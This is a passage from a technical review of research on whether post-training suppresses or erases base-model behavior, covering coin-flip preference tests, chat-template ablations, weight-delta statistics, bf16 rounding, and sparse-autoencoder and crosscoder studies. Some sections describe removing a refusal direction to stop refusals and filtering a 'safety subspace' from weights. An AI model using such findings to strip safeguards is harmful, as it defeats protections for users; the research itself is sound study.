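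A test by Marks and colleagues gives the clearest sign that post-training affects more than the assistant's own turns. In one prompt, a user gives the model two possible tasks and says a coin flip will decide between them. Heads means calculating the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails means writing a program to help poison a city's water supply. The prompt ends just before the user reports the result, so the model's next word is part of the user's turn. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

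Marks and colleagues built 50 such prompts by pairing five tasks that the model prefers with five that it avoids, using each pair twice so that the preferred task was once on heads and once on tails. Sonnet 4.5 gave clearly higher probability to the outcome that led to its preferred task, while its base model usually stayed near 50%. Post-training normally trains a model only on the assistant's words. If it had merely taught the model to play a character when that character speaks, Sonnet 4.5 should also have stayed near 50% when predicting the user's coin flip.

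Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the test on open models with 400 prompts. The prompts paired each of ten harmless tasks with each of ten harmful ones in four arrangements, which varied the order of the tasks and the side of the coin assigned to each, so that any bias toward the word "heads" or the first task cancels out. The base models stayed close to even, with a mild lean in the largest Qwen model. Most post-trained models favored the harmless outcome, usually more strongly in larger models. The average probability of the harmless outcome was about 54% in Llama 3.1 8B and 83% in Qwen 2.5 14B. One small Gemma model leaned slightly the other way, and Nguyen could not explain why. The lean was not consistently stronger with the chat template's tokens than in plain text, so the tokens do not cause it.

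The models' lean toward the harmless outcome seems to follow the assistant's character rather than anything post-training taught them about users. Nguyen argues that safety training contains many harmful requests, so learning about users should make a harmful outcome look more likely. That argument is not decisive, because most post-training conversations are presumably harmless. A second experiment is more persuasive. Nguyen took models that other researchers had fine-tuned to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. The user messages in that training were ordinary and benign, so they gave the models no evidence of malicious users. Yet the fine-tuning on money or sports cut Qwen 2.5 14B's probability for the harmless outcome from 81% to about 55%, and pushed Llama 3.1 8B's below 50%. The lean also tended to be stronger for pairs of tasks where the model, answering as the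 assistant, stated a stronger preference (a correlation of 0.46 across six models).

One explanation, which Marks and colleagues call *persona leakage*, is that post-training makes the assistant's traits more likely in everything the model writes, whoever is speaking. This is compatible with the operating-system view. Alternatively, the network itself may have acquired the assistant's preferences, or it may have learned to predict stories that go the way the assistant would like. Nguyen's results fit both persona leakage and a network with its own preferences. Nguyen proposes repeating the test on models trained to have quite different characters, to see whether the lean changes with the character.

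OLMo, a fully open model family, has a public checkpoint from the end of each training stage. In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, the lean appeared during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. It never appeared in OLMo 3 32B Think, whose DPO pairs compared reasoning on problems rather than conduct in a chat.

Nguyen also used a *logit lens*, which applies a model's final output step to its intermediate layers to see what it would predict if it stopped there. On a scale where 0 is a fair coin and 1 is certainty of the harmless outcome, the base model's preference peaked at 0.31 in the intermediate layers, and the last layers reduced it to 0.10. SFT flattened the peak. DPO then produced a higher one, about 0.60, of which 0.40 reached the output. The base model's nearly even output therefore hid a preference, but post-training did not simply uncover it.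 Nguyen interprets this as DPO rebuilding a preference that SFT had wiped out. SFT may not have wiped it out entirely, since a logit lens can miss information that a layer holds in another form.

Marks and colleagues find that post-trained models are extremely resistant to writing certain kinds of very harmful text in any format, including plain documents outside a conversation. They gave Sonnet 4.5 the start of a document presented as instructions for making anthrax, with the first step already written, and the model changed the subject every time. However, they report no base-model comparison for this prompt, and a base model might also fail to supply the instructions if its pretraining data didn't contain them.

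### The same weights with and without the template

If the chat template alone suppressed the base model's behavior, removing it should bring that behavior back. *As a Language Model* tests this on how models talk about themselves, using eight pairs of base and post-trained models with up to 9 billion parameters. A judge model marked each answer for disclaimers ("I'm just a language model") and for claims of experience ("I feel").

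| | Base model, plain text | Post-trained model, plain text | Post-trained model, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Answers claiming experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

Removing the template does not return a post-trained model to its base behavior. Of the 41-point rise in disclaimers, 24 points remain without the template, so more than half of the change comes from the weights. Without the template, the post-trained model also claims experience more often than either its base model or the same model with the template.

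Averaged at a middle layer, the post-trained model's activations without its template lie 38% of the way from the base model's activations to those of the post-trained model with its template, though that average mixes everything that differs between the conditions. In three of the models, the experimenter found a direction in the activations associated with disclaimers. Adding it during plain-text generation raised disclaimers to at least the level that the template produces. The template may work partly by shifting activations in that direction.

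*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) tests base models inside the chat templates of their post-trained versions. It measures how firmly a model holds an answer in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The template had little effect on most base models. The post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, along with Tülu 3, were about as firm in plain text as in chat. An 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant was firmer in plain text than the 70-billion-parameter base model (5.0 logits against 3.5). An opinion in the prompt could still sway all the post-trained models without the template. Larger models gave more weight to an expert's opinion relative to the user's both before and after post-training, so this trait came from pretraining.

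The largest comparison of this kind is *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026), which tested 120 pairs of models, each a base model and its post-trained version, on predicting 10,050 human decisions in repeated games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and cooperation. It measured the probability each model gave to each choice and counted which model in a pair tracked the human decisions better. With each model in its usual format, the base model won 213 comparisons and the post-trained model 22, a ratio of 9.7 to 1. The ratio was 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat template and 5.0 to 1 when both received identical plain text, so plain text did not restore the base models' predictive skill in the post-trained models.

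The result reversed when players had no shared history. Post-trained models won 4.1 to 1 on games played once and 2.2 to 1 on choices between lotteries, and they also did better in the first round of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training preserves the relevant knowledge and changes which patterns the model expresses. They cite the reweighting formula and give retaliation as an example of low-reward behavior. The reversal rules out general damage, but it cannot show that the knowledge of how people bluff and bear grudges is intact, because a model could lose some of that knowledge and still predict lottery choices well.

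### Predicting ordinary text

Another approach is to measure how well each model predicts existing human-written text, without having it generate any. The usual score is *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. If post-training left the pretrained distribution unchanged outside chat, perplexity on ordinary documents should stay the same.

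Post-training can considerably raise a model's perplexity on ordinary text, meaning that the model predicts the text less well. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BEHAVIORBOX*, measured perplexity on about 80 million words of web pages, books, code, papers and encyclopedia articles. After post-training, it rose from 9.86 to 13.91 for Llama 2 7B and from 9.80 to 12.76 for OLMo 2 7B. By comparison, perplexity was about one point higher for a 7-billion-parameter base model than for a 13-billion-parameter one.

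Post-training made Llama 2 7B worse at some kinds of plain text and better at others. Tjuatja and Neubig searched for kinds of text on which either the base or the chat version clearly beat the other, and found 26. The chat version did better on 17 of them, including narrative style, web markup and common phrases. The base version did better on the others, including source notes and archival formatting.

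Yuan, Shao and Li (2025), in *Information Capacity*, found the same decline across several families, using a score based on how well a model can compress text. For Seed-OSS, a 36-billion-parameter model, the score fell from 0.176 to 0.160 after post-training. By their formula, this corresponds to a rise from about 2.6 to 3.2 bits per token. Two base versions of Seed-OSS, one pretrained with synthetic instruction data and one without, differ by less than 0.002 bits per token. Seeing instructions and answers during pretraining therefore had almost no effect on compression, while post-training added over half a bit per token. Yuan and colleagues attribute the decline to the more elaborate reinforcement learning in recent models, but they compare finished models that differ in many ways, so they have not isolated the effect of reinforcement learning.

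A model can score worse on text without having lost knowledge. Yuan and colleagues also tested base models at a lower *temperature*, which sharpens the output probabilities without changing the weights. For Qwen3 8B, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 raised the loss from 2.87 to 3.17 bits per token, although the model's ranking of possible next tokens stayed the same. Post-training may have a similar effect, since the firmer answers in the sycophancy study were firmer in plain text too. But uniform sharpening could not explain why chat models do better on some kinds of text. *EvoLM* (2025) gives another reason to interpret these scores cautiously, because it found almost no correlation between perplexity and task accuracy among post-trained models.

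### Simulating what people think

Surveys can test whether a model still contains something that it no longer produces. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) put 59 questions about the economy from a 2019 Pew survey to three pairs of models in two ways. In *emulation*, the model answers many times as an individual respondent, and the researchers add up the answers. In *estimation*, the model states what share of people would choose each option. The errors below are the share of responses that would have to change to match the real survey.

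| Model pair | Emulation error: base / post-trained | Estimation error: base / post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 / 0.458 | 0.236 / 0.213 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.248 / 0.372 | 0.278 / 0.285 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.274 / 0.427 | 0.223 / 0.185 |

Post-training made all three models much worse at speaking as a population, though two of them got better at describing one. The post-trained models' answers were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another in wording as the base models' answers were, even though the researchers had raised the temperature to encourage variety. The post-trained models also roughly doubled the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans, while the base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size.

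This is roughly what we would expect if the representation stays and the readout changes. The post-trained model can report the spread of opinion, so it evidently holds that information, but its sampled answers no longer have that spread. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that the Assistant is playing the respondent, so the same character produces every answer. They acknowledge that a plain loss of variety would also explain the results. The formats also differed, since base models continued an interview transcript while post-trained models followed an instruction to play a participant. The base models were not especially accurate either. On average, the 32-billion-parameter base model did no better than a guess that gives every option the same share, which has an error of 0.271.

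### Reachable behavior and an intact distribution

The notebook metadata that Claude Opus 4.6 produced shows that it can still write base-like text, but this resemblance is weak evidence that the whole pretrained distribution is still there. The perplexities of Llama 2 7B and its chat version differ by about half a bit per word, or 50 bits over a typical 100-word passage of ordinary text. The chat model therefore gives the passage a probability about a quadrillion times smaller than the base model does, yet both models could still write pages that a reader would take for web text.

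Missing behavior is equally hard to interpret, because reweighting alone can make a behavior too rare to sample. A stricter test would compare the probabilities the base and post-trained models assign to the same continuations, after correcting for overall sharpening. If the post-trained model's probability ratios between equally rewarded continuations matched the base model's across many subjects, that would be good evidence for suppression. The perplexity results suggest that the match would be better for some kinds of text than for others.

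## How much the weights change, and what small changes can do

An optimally trained model and a filtered base model can give identical outputs, so many researchers compare weights instead. A language model stores its weights in a few hundred arrays of numbers, most of them matrices. Let W be one of these matrices in the base model, and ΔW the change that post-training made to it. The *relative size* of the change is

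‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖,

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The *sparsity* of ΔW is the share of its entries that are zero, meaning that those weights stayed the same. Its *rank* is the number of independent directions in which it changes the matrix's output.

Most measured weight deltas from post-training are small, but a small delta doesn't imply that the base model is still there and that post-training only suppressed its behavior.

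### Small changes to almost every matrix

*Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) compared eight open base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The average relative change in the weights ranged from 0.6% in Mistral 7B v0.3 to 11.0% in Llama 3.2 3B and 15.6% in Llama 3.2 1B. Almost every weight array changed. Only 2 of 339 stayed identical in Qwen2.5 7B, and none of 291 did in Llama 3.1 8B. But the weights kept nearly the same overall direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 (1 would mean exactly the same direction).

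These percentages depend on how the changes are averaged. Wang's figure for Qwen2.5 0.5B is 4.5%. Altaf (*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, 2026) counted only the large matrices that perform most of the computation and got 7.8%.

Continued pretraining changes a model's weights far more than post-training does. Alibaba made its Qwen2.5 code and math models by training the base models further on specialized text. Wang found cosines of 0.52 to 0.75 between these models and their bases, and Altaf found changes of 89% to 156% in three of them. Wang also built mixtures partway between post-trained models and their bases and tested how well they predicted Wikipedia text. In four of five cases, the loss fell steadily as the mixture moved toward the base model, which suggests that the two models share most of their internal mechanisms. The exception was Llama 3.2 1B, the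 most heavily changed model of the eight, where the loss rose by about 3.9 bits per token.

Most of the change can come from a single stage of training. In OLMo 2 1B, Altaf found that SFT changed the weights by 9.8%, preference tuning with DPO by 0.4% and reinforcement learning by 0.3%. Altaf measured the SFT change from the SFT model's actual parent, which turned out not to be the main release of the base model. The later stages can still matter. In a larger and newer OLMo model, Nguyen found that the lean toward harmless outcomes appeared during DPO.

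### Sparse updates and rounding

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) reported in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* that reinforcement learning changed 5% to 30% of a model's weights, while SFT changed 85% to 94%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, ended with 86% of its weights unchanged after about 8,000 steps. In two experiments, Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the training but updated only the weights that had changed the first time. The resulting models scored slightly higher than the models from the first runs and shared over 90% of their weights with them.

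Much of the sparsity in weight changes comes from the number format, so it doesn't establish that post-training leaves most of the base model untouched. Developers usually run and release models in *bf16*, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Rounding to bf16 erases a change to a weight w if the change is smaller than about |w|/256. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008. A reinforcement learning step often moves a weight by about a millionth, so the stored value would change only after around 80 steps in the same direction.

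Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights received a nonzero gradient at each step, but about 99% of the bf16 values stayed the same. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) also attributes the sparse weight updates in a 30-billion-parameter model to the conversion from 32-bit numbers to bf16. When Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their training entirely in 32-bit numbers, the models performed just as well and the updates were no longer sparse.

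Rounding explains only part of the sparsity. Training software commonly keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights, in which small steps add up over a run. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make this point in *The Path Not Taken*. They measured sparsity again with a test designed for bf16 and found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, against 0.6% to 18.8% for SFT. They also compared five runs that started from the same model but used different data and methods. In one typical layer, about 58% of the weights that changed in at least one of two runs changed in both, compared with about 43% expected by chance. The starting model therefore influences where the larger changes fall, and rounding hides many of the smaller ones.

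How much the weights change seems to depend more on the source of the training text than on the training method. Mukherjee and colleagues found that SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged. DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. This fits the reweighting account, since a model should need less adjustment to favor answers it already gives.

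### Why nearly full rank says little

Mukherjee and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning updates had 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum possible rank. This is weak evidence against a simple gate, which might need only a few directions. Rank counts every direction, however small the change along it, and a little random noise is enough to give a matrix full rank.

Altaf compared weight updates with random matrices of the same shape. After SFT on Qwen2.5 0.5B, the update had a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. Its strongest direction held 4.2% of its total squared size, compared with 0.6% in the random matrix. However, 97% of the update's directions were at least 1% as strong as the strongest one, close to the random matrix's 99.6%, so the update looked almost like noise by that count.

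Rounding can produce much of that tail. In OLMo 2 1B, only 13% of the directions in the DPO update and 3% of those in the reinforcement learning update were stronger than rounding alone could produce. The ranks that Mukherjee and colleagues reported also came from bf16 models, so rounding may have inflated them too.

An update concentrated in a few directions does not by itself indicate a gate either. Training on Wikipedia or Python code gave updates about as concentrated as those from instruction data. Altaf also ran DPO with half of the preference labels swapped, which left no net preference to learn, and the update had almost the same shape as one from real preferences. Training on text with scrambled word order gave the most concentrated update.

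### Equal sizes, unequal effects

The size of a weight change is a poor guide to its effect. For example, take a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix W whose entries are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/1,000. It turns an input of length 1 into an output of length about 1, and its Frobenius norm is about √1,000, or 31.6. A 3% change to W therefore has a norm of about 0.95.

If that change is random, it spreads evenly over all 1,000 input directions and moves the output for any given input by about 0.95/√1,000 = 0.03. Now suppose instead that the change is

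ΔW = 0.95 · u vᵀ,

where u and v are vectors of length 1. This matrix has rank one. For the input v, it moves the output by 0.95, nearly the length of the output itself. For inputs perpendicular to v, it does nothing. The two changes have the same norm, but one affects the input v about 32 times as strongly as the other.

Altaf ran a similar comparison on a real model, Qwen3 0.6B, whose post-training changed its weights by 12.7%. Altaf added random updates of the same size to the base model, matrix by matrix, and tested the resulting models on GSM8K math problems. One of the random updates kept the real update's *singular values*, the strengths of its separate directions, but randomized the directions themselves.

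| Version of Qwen3 0.6B | GSM8K score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 59.5% |
| Base model plus a random update (two draws) | 4.1%, 4.8% |
| Base model plus random directions with the real singular values | 5.8% |
| Post-trained model | 64.5% |
| Post-trained model plus a random update | 11.9% |

The random updates were over four times as large as the change in the worked example, and they disturbed every layer, so errors could build up. Only 7% to 8% of the altered base models' answers were correct, even excluding those that ran past the length limit, compared with 63% for the original. The real update was just as large, but it left the model slightly better at math.

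Post-training preserved the model's arithmetic but hurt its prediction of ordinary text more than the random updates did. On Wikipedia text, the random updates raised the base model's perplexity from 18.1 to 33.1, and the real update raised it to 50.1, although sharper output probabilities could account for part of the difference. Altaf also gave the base model's plain-text prompt to a model with the real update, and it scored only 19.9%. Even without a chat template, it tended to write long, chat-style reasoning that hit the length limit. That model still had the base model's embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens), and the mismatch between them and the updated weights may have lowered its score.

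The control undermines an argument by Wu and colleagues (2025), who concluded that post-training is superficial because it barely changes the *effective rank* of the weights, a smoothed count of the directions a matrix uses. In Qwen3 0.6B, the real update changed the effective rank by 0.13%, while the random updates that wrecked the model changed it by only about 0.5%.

The size of the weight change is also a weak predictor of forgetting, and the change in the model's outputs is a better one. In a small image classifier, Shenfeld and colleagues found that different measures of weight change explained between 34% and 58% of the variation in how much the model forgot. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, explained 96% in the classifier and 71% in their language model experiments.

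Weight changes too small to survive rounding to bf16 can still affect a model's behavior. In *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, Gao and Gao (2026) trained a model on logic puzzles with reinforcement learning. The 32-bit model's score rose from 17% to 84% after one step, while a copy rounded to bf16 was still at 19% after three. One step is unlikely to have taught the model logic, so it presumably had most of the needed ability already. In a run on programming problems, the rounded copy scored 59.8% and the 32-bit master 9.1%, although rounding alters each weight by at most about 0.4%, a smaller relative change than any Wang found between a base model and its post-trained version.

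### Compressing the delta

Another way to judge how much post-training adds is to see how far the weight changes can be simplified before the model gets worse. In *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates*, Kuyumdzhiev and Cholakov (2025) recorded only whether each weight in a matrix went up or down, plus one scale for each row or column. They trained the scales to reproduce the post-trained model's outputs. The compressed files were five to eight times smaller than full models, and average benchmark accuracy did not fall. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 69.3% to 70.2%.

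Scores on these benchmarks therefore depend little on the exact size of each weight change. But the benchmarks were multiple-choice questions about science and common sense, and did not measure refusals, style or character. The comparison also included no score for the base model, which might do well on many of these questions without any weight changes.

*Sparsity May Be All You Need* (Rios, Dognin and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Yu and colleagues (2024) that randomly dropping up to 99% of the weight changes from fine-tuning causes little loss of performance. The paper's own method trains a small random subset of a model's weights. On text classification, it was competitive with LoRA, a common method that freezes the model and trains small added matrices. These results suggest that many different sets of weights can carry the same new behavior.

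Redundancy also varies with the training method. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) finds that removing part of an SFT update has little effect on performance, while removing part of a reinforcement learning update clearly lowers it. So SFT makes the larger change, but more of it is redundant. An update that can be described briefly can still destroy something in the base model, as can the short programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured.

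### Looking for a separate safety component

If post-training suppressed behavior by adding a removable mechanism, some part of the weight change might affect only safety. Developers could then protect that part during later fine-tuning, and attackers could remove it. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a part in five Llama and Qwen models.

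The researchers took the strongest directions in the weight difference between each base model and its aligned version as a candidate "safety subspace". They then fine-tuned the aligned model on either math problems or harmful answers and kept only the part of each update that lay in the subspace. Both kinds of training were more effective with these directions than with random ones. The candidate directions appear to be ones in which any change has a strong effect.

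Ponkshe and colleagues then mixed harmful examples into the math data and tried to filter the harm out of the resulting update. In Qwen2.5 3B, the unfiltered update raised math accuracy from 61% to 73% and harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99 on a five-point scale. Filtering out half of the update's directions lowered accuracy to 65% and harmfulness to 1.69. The filter therefore removed a larger share of the math gain (two-thirds) than of the added harm (a little over half). Filtering individual layers worked no better.

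They also looked for a safety subspace elsewhere in the weights. If one existed, harmful fine-tuning and alignment training should have changed the weights along many of the same directions, since one reduces safety and the other increases it. Instead, the strongest overlap was between harmful fine-tuning and math training.

That last test may not be sensitive enough to detect a gate. Altaf found that two DPO runs on real preferences had an overlap of 0.28 in their strongest directions, about the same as the 0.27 between one of them and the run on half-swapped labels. Comparing the updates entry by entry, including their signs, did distinguish the runs. So two updates can use the same directions but train the model to do different things. The filtering results are stronger evidence because they come from measuring behavior.

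These findings are evidence against a gate with its own block of directions in the weights, but they don't rule out gating altogether. A mechanism that controls refusal could use the same weights as useful skills, or depend on a weak or nonlinear combination of directions that these tests would miss. In either case, post-training would still be suppressing behavior, but nobody could remove the gate by filtering the weights.

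### From a small delta to suppression

The worked example also shows that a small delta can remove something completely. Choose

ΔW = −(Wv) vᵀ.

The new matrix sends v to zero and treats every input perpendicular to v as before. This change has a norm of about 1, or 3.2% of the norm of W. Because squared norms add up, a 10% change is enough to erase the matrix's response to 10 of its 1,000 input directions. A real model has other layers and paths that might carry the same information, so erasing a behavior could take a larger change. But a 10% relative change is well within the range that Wang measured, so post-training could remove some narrow behaviors.

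A large change in the weights can leave a model's behavior unchanged. Wang shuffled the internal units in one block of Qwen2.5 1.5B and rearranged the connecting weights to match. The block still computed the same function, up to rounding error, but the cosine similarity between its weights and those of the post-trained model fell from about 1 to 0.002.

Small weight changes are still good evidence against the view that post-training removes behavior by rebuilding the whole model. Post-trained models stay far closer to their base models than models given continued pretraining do, and most can be blended with their bases without a jump in loss. Much of the machinery learned in pretraining therefore probably survives. A particular behavior could be gone anyway, because deleting it might take only a small fraction of the total change.

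Subtracting post-training's weight changes always restores the base model, whatever those changes did, so this recovery is not evidence that post-training suppressed the behavior rather than removed it. Recovering base behavior with a small adapter trained without access to the base weights would be better evidence, particularly if the behavior also returned on topics absent from the adapter's training data.

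## Whether internal features survive post-training

Weight deltas measure how much post-training changed a model's weights, but they don't show changes in what the model represents. To study those, researchers compare the activations of the base model and the chat model (the post-trained version). Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token. If features found in the base model also describe the chat model's activations, then post-training has kept much of the way the base model represents information.

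In most comparisons of base and post-trained models, internal features survive post-training. This is evidence that post-training doesn't rebuild the model's internals. It doesn't settle whether the base model's behavior is still there, because post-training can change how the model uses a feature without removing it.

### Reading a chat model with its base model's features

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, use a common version. For an activation x, it computes

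z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc),
x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The encoder W_enc gives every feature a score. TopK keeps the *k* highest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so x̂ is a weighted sum of the directions of the remaining features, plus a learned offset. Training adjusts the SAE to minimize the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². Galichin and colleagues used 65,536 features, let 100 be active at a time, and trained on 2 billion tokens. Because so few can be active together, each feature tends to specialize in a recognizable concept, such as Python code.

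To test whether a base model's features transfer to the chat model, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the base model's activations at one layer. They then run the chat model, replacing its activations at that layer with the SAE's reconstructions. If the base model's features fail to capture information that the later layers use, the prediction loss rises. Every SAE loses some information, so the fair comparison is with an SAE trained on the chat model.

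Kissane and colleagues introduced this test in 2024. Mistral 7B's chat version had a loss of 1.70 on ordinary text, which rose to 10.37 when they replaced the activations at a middle layer with zeros. The base model's SAE gave nearly the same loss as the chat model's own SAE, though it needed more active features per token. Qwen 1.5 0.5B gave a similar result.

There were two exceptions. The SAEs failed on unusually large activations, which made up less than 1% of the total and occurred mostly at line breaks and at the token that marks the start of a text. Kissane and colleagues left these out of the main test. They later trained the base Mistral SAE on 5 million more tokens, and it matched a chat SAE trained from scratch on 800 million, even with the large activations included. The small amount of extra training suggests that the base dictionary was already nearly right, although nobody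 checked whether its features kept their meanings. The base SAE also did not transfer in Gemma v1 2B, whose weights differ unusually much between the base and chat versions.

Whether features survive may also depend on layer depth. *DLM-Scope* (2026) ran the test on Dream 7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In the instruction-tuned model, the base model's SAE worked about as well as the tuned model's own at every layer tested except the deepest. That layer is the closest to the output, so the result is consistent with a change in readout, though it comes from a single model.

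Average loss is a poor way to detect rare features. Suppose post-training adds a feature that is active on one token in 1,000 and accounts for 10% of the variation in activations on those tokens. A base SAE that missed the feature would leave only about 0.01% more of the total variation unexplained, which is too little to notice. A feature that controls whether the model refuses a request could easily be that rare.

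### Old features in new places

Galichin and colleagues repeated the test on six pairs of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, at three depths in each. Moving from web text to chat text raised the share of unexplained variation by about 5%, even in the base model. Switching to the chat model's activations added only another 2% to 3%, so most of the increase came from the unfamiliar text, not post-training. The Qwen2.5 models showed almost no increase, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data.

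Transfer could have a dull explanation, which is that the two models' activations are almost identical. To rule this out, the researchers ran both models on the same web text and kept only the tokens where the activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These were 13% to 17% of all tokens, depending on the layer. They then calculated two ratios:

ER = ‖x_chat − SAE(x_chat)‖² / ‖x_chat − x_base‖²,
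IR = |F_base ∩ F_chat| / |F_base ∪ F_chat|,

where F_base and F_chat are the sets of features active in each model. ER came out between 0.3 and 0.7, so the base SAE's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base model's own activation was. IR was between 0.1 and 0.5, which means that at most half of the features active in either model were active in both. Galichin and colleagues call this *feature drift*. On their account, post-training changes when existing features activate and creates few new ones.

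The numbers are consistent with more new features than that account suggests. An ER of 0.5 means that the part of the chat activation that the base features miss is half as large as the whole difference between the two models. Some of that part is the error any SAE makes, but some could be a direction the base model never had. A low IR is also hard to interpret alone, because a small shift can swap features that were close to the cutoff.

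Their case study of refusal has the same ambiguity. They took the refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B to be the chat model's average activation on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones. They then identified the 64 features of the base SAE that responded most selectively to harmful requests in each model, base and chat. Only five features were on both lists. A combination of the chat model's 64 features had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, compared with 0.34 for the base model's 64. Removing the chat model's combination from the chat model stopped most of its refusals.

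So features already in the base model, activated by different inputs, can carry much of a behavior that post-training taught. But a cosine of 0.51 accounts for only about a quarter of the direction's squared length (0.51² = 0.26), and the rest might include something new. The researchers also read the chat model at the end of its template and the base model at a plain line break, and this difference in prompt format could explain part of the gap between the two lists.

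### Features that only the chat model has

A base SAE describes the chat model entirely in the base model's terms, so it cannot show a new feature even when there is one. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a tool without this restriction in 2024, on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. A *crosscoder* learns one dictionary from both models at once. For each text it computes a single set of feature strengths fⱼ, but every feature has two directions, one for each model:

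x̂_base = Σ fⱼ dⱼ_base + b_base,
x̂_chat = Σ fⱼ dⱼ_chat + b_chat.

A feature that helps reconstruct both models has a direction of substantial length in each. If its base direction shrinks to nearly zero length, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Between 4,000 and 5,000 features seemed specific to each model. Some base-only features represented conversations that went against what Claude's training encourages, as one would expect if post-training had removed something. But most of the model-specific features had no clear interpretation. Almost all shared features pointed the same way in both models. For a few thousand, the two directions had little or even negative correlation, and they suspected that the chat model was using an old concept in a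 new way.

Many such model-specific features turned out to be artifacts of the training method. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced the problem to the penalty that keeps the number of active features low, which is

fⱼ · (‖dⱼ_base‖ + ‖dⱼ_chat‖).

This penalty can shrink a weak base direction to zero even though the base model represents the concept. It can also split one shared concept in two. A single shared feature of strength α incurs a penalty of α(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖). A base-only feature and a chat-only feature, each of strength α, together incur the same penalty, α‖d_base‖ + α‖d_chat‖, so the penalty does not favor the shared feature, even though it is the correct description.

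To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues calculated how strongly each supposedly chat-only feature was present in the base model's activations relative to the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. The table counts a feature as falsely chat-only if its ratio was above 0.6. They also trained crosscoders with a method called BatchTopK, which limits how many features can be active and doesn't penalize the length of their directions. Under that limit, splitting a concept into two features uses up two of the allowed active features instead of one.

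| Chat model | Chat-only features, original penalty | Of which false | Chat-only features, BatchTopK | Of which false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |

The Gemma dictionary had 73,728 features, so the corrected share of chat-only features is about 0.2%. The number of base-only features fell from 1,437 to 5. Minder and colleagues did not examine them closely, but if post-training had deleted many of the base model's concepts, there should have been more than five base-only features. They also compared a small reasoning model with a version that had received much longer reinforcement learning. With BatchTopK, they found no features exclusive to the second model.

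The percentage depends on the cutoff. In Gemma's BatchTopK crosscoder, 301 features had ratios below 0.2, 979 below 0.4 and 2,035 (almost 3% of the dictionary) below 0.6. The base model seems to lack a small number of features almost entirely and to have a larger number in weaker form.

The core features are about being an assistant. Several respond to different grounds for refusal, one to requests for dangerous instructions and another to stereotypes. Another responds to questions about the model's own feelings, nearly four times as strongly to "When were you scared?" as to "When are people scared?" Others detect false claims by the user or requests for an answer of a certain length. About 40% of the chat-only features activate mainly on the tokens of the chat template. This helps explain why behavior changes when a user drops the template, although the earlier plain-text comparisons showed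 that much of post-training's effect remains without it.

Although these features are few, they affect the chat model's predictions. Minder and colleagues added about 1,600 of the most chat-specific features to the base model's activations, then ran the rest of the computation through the chat model. This halved the gap between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own at the start of an answer.

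Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that now activates on different inputs. The crosscoder computes a single activation strength for both models, so if a concept has the same direction in both but only the chat model activates it after a harmful request, the crosscoder may record a chat-only feature. Galichin and colleagues would call this change drift. The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since "the chat model has a refusal feature that the base model lacks" and "the chat model uses old features to refuse" can describe the same change.

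### The directions for truth and refusal

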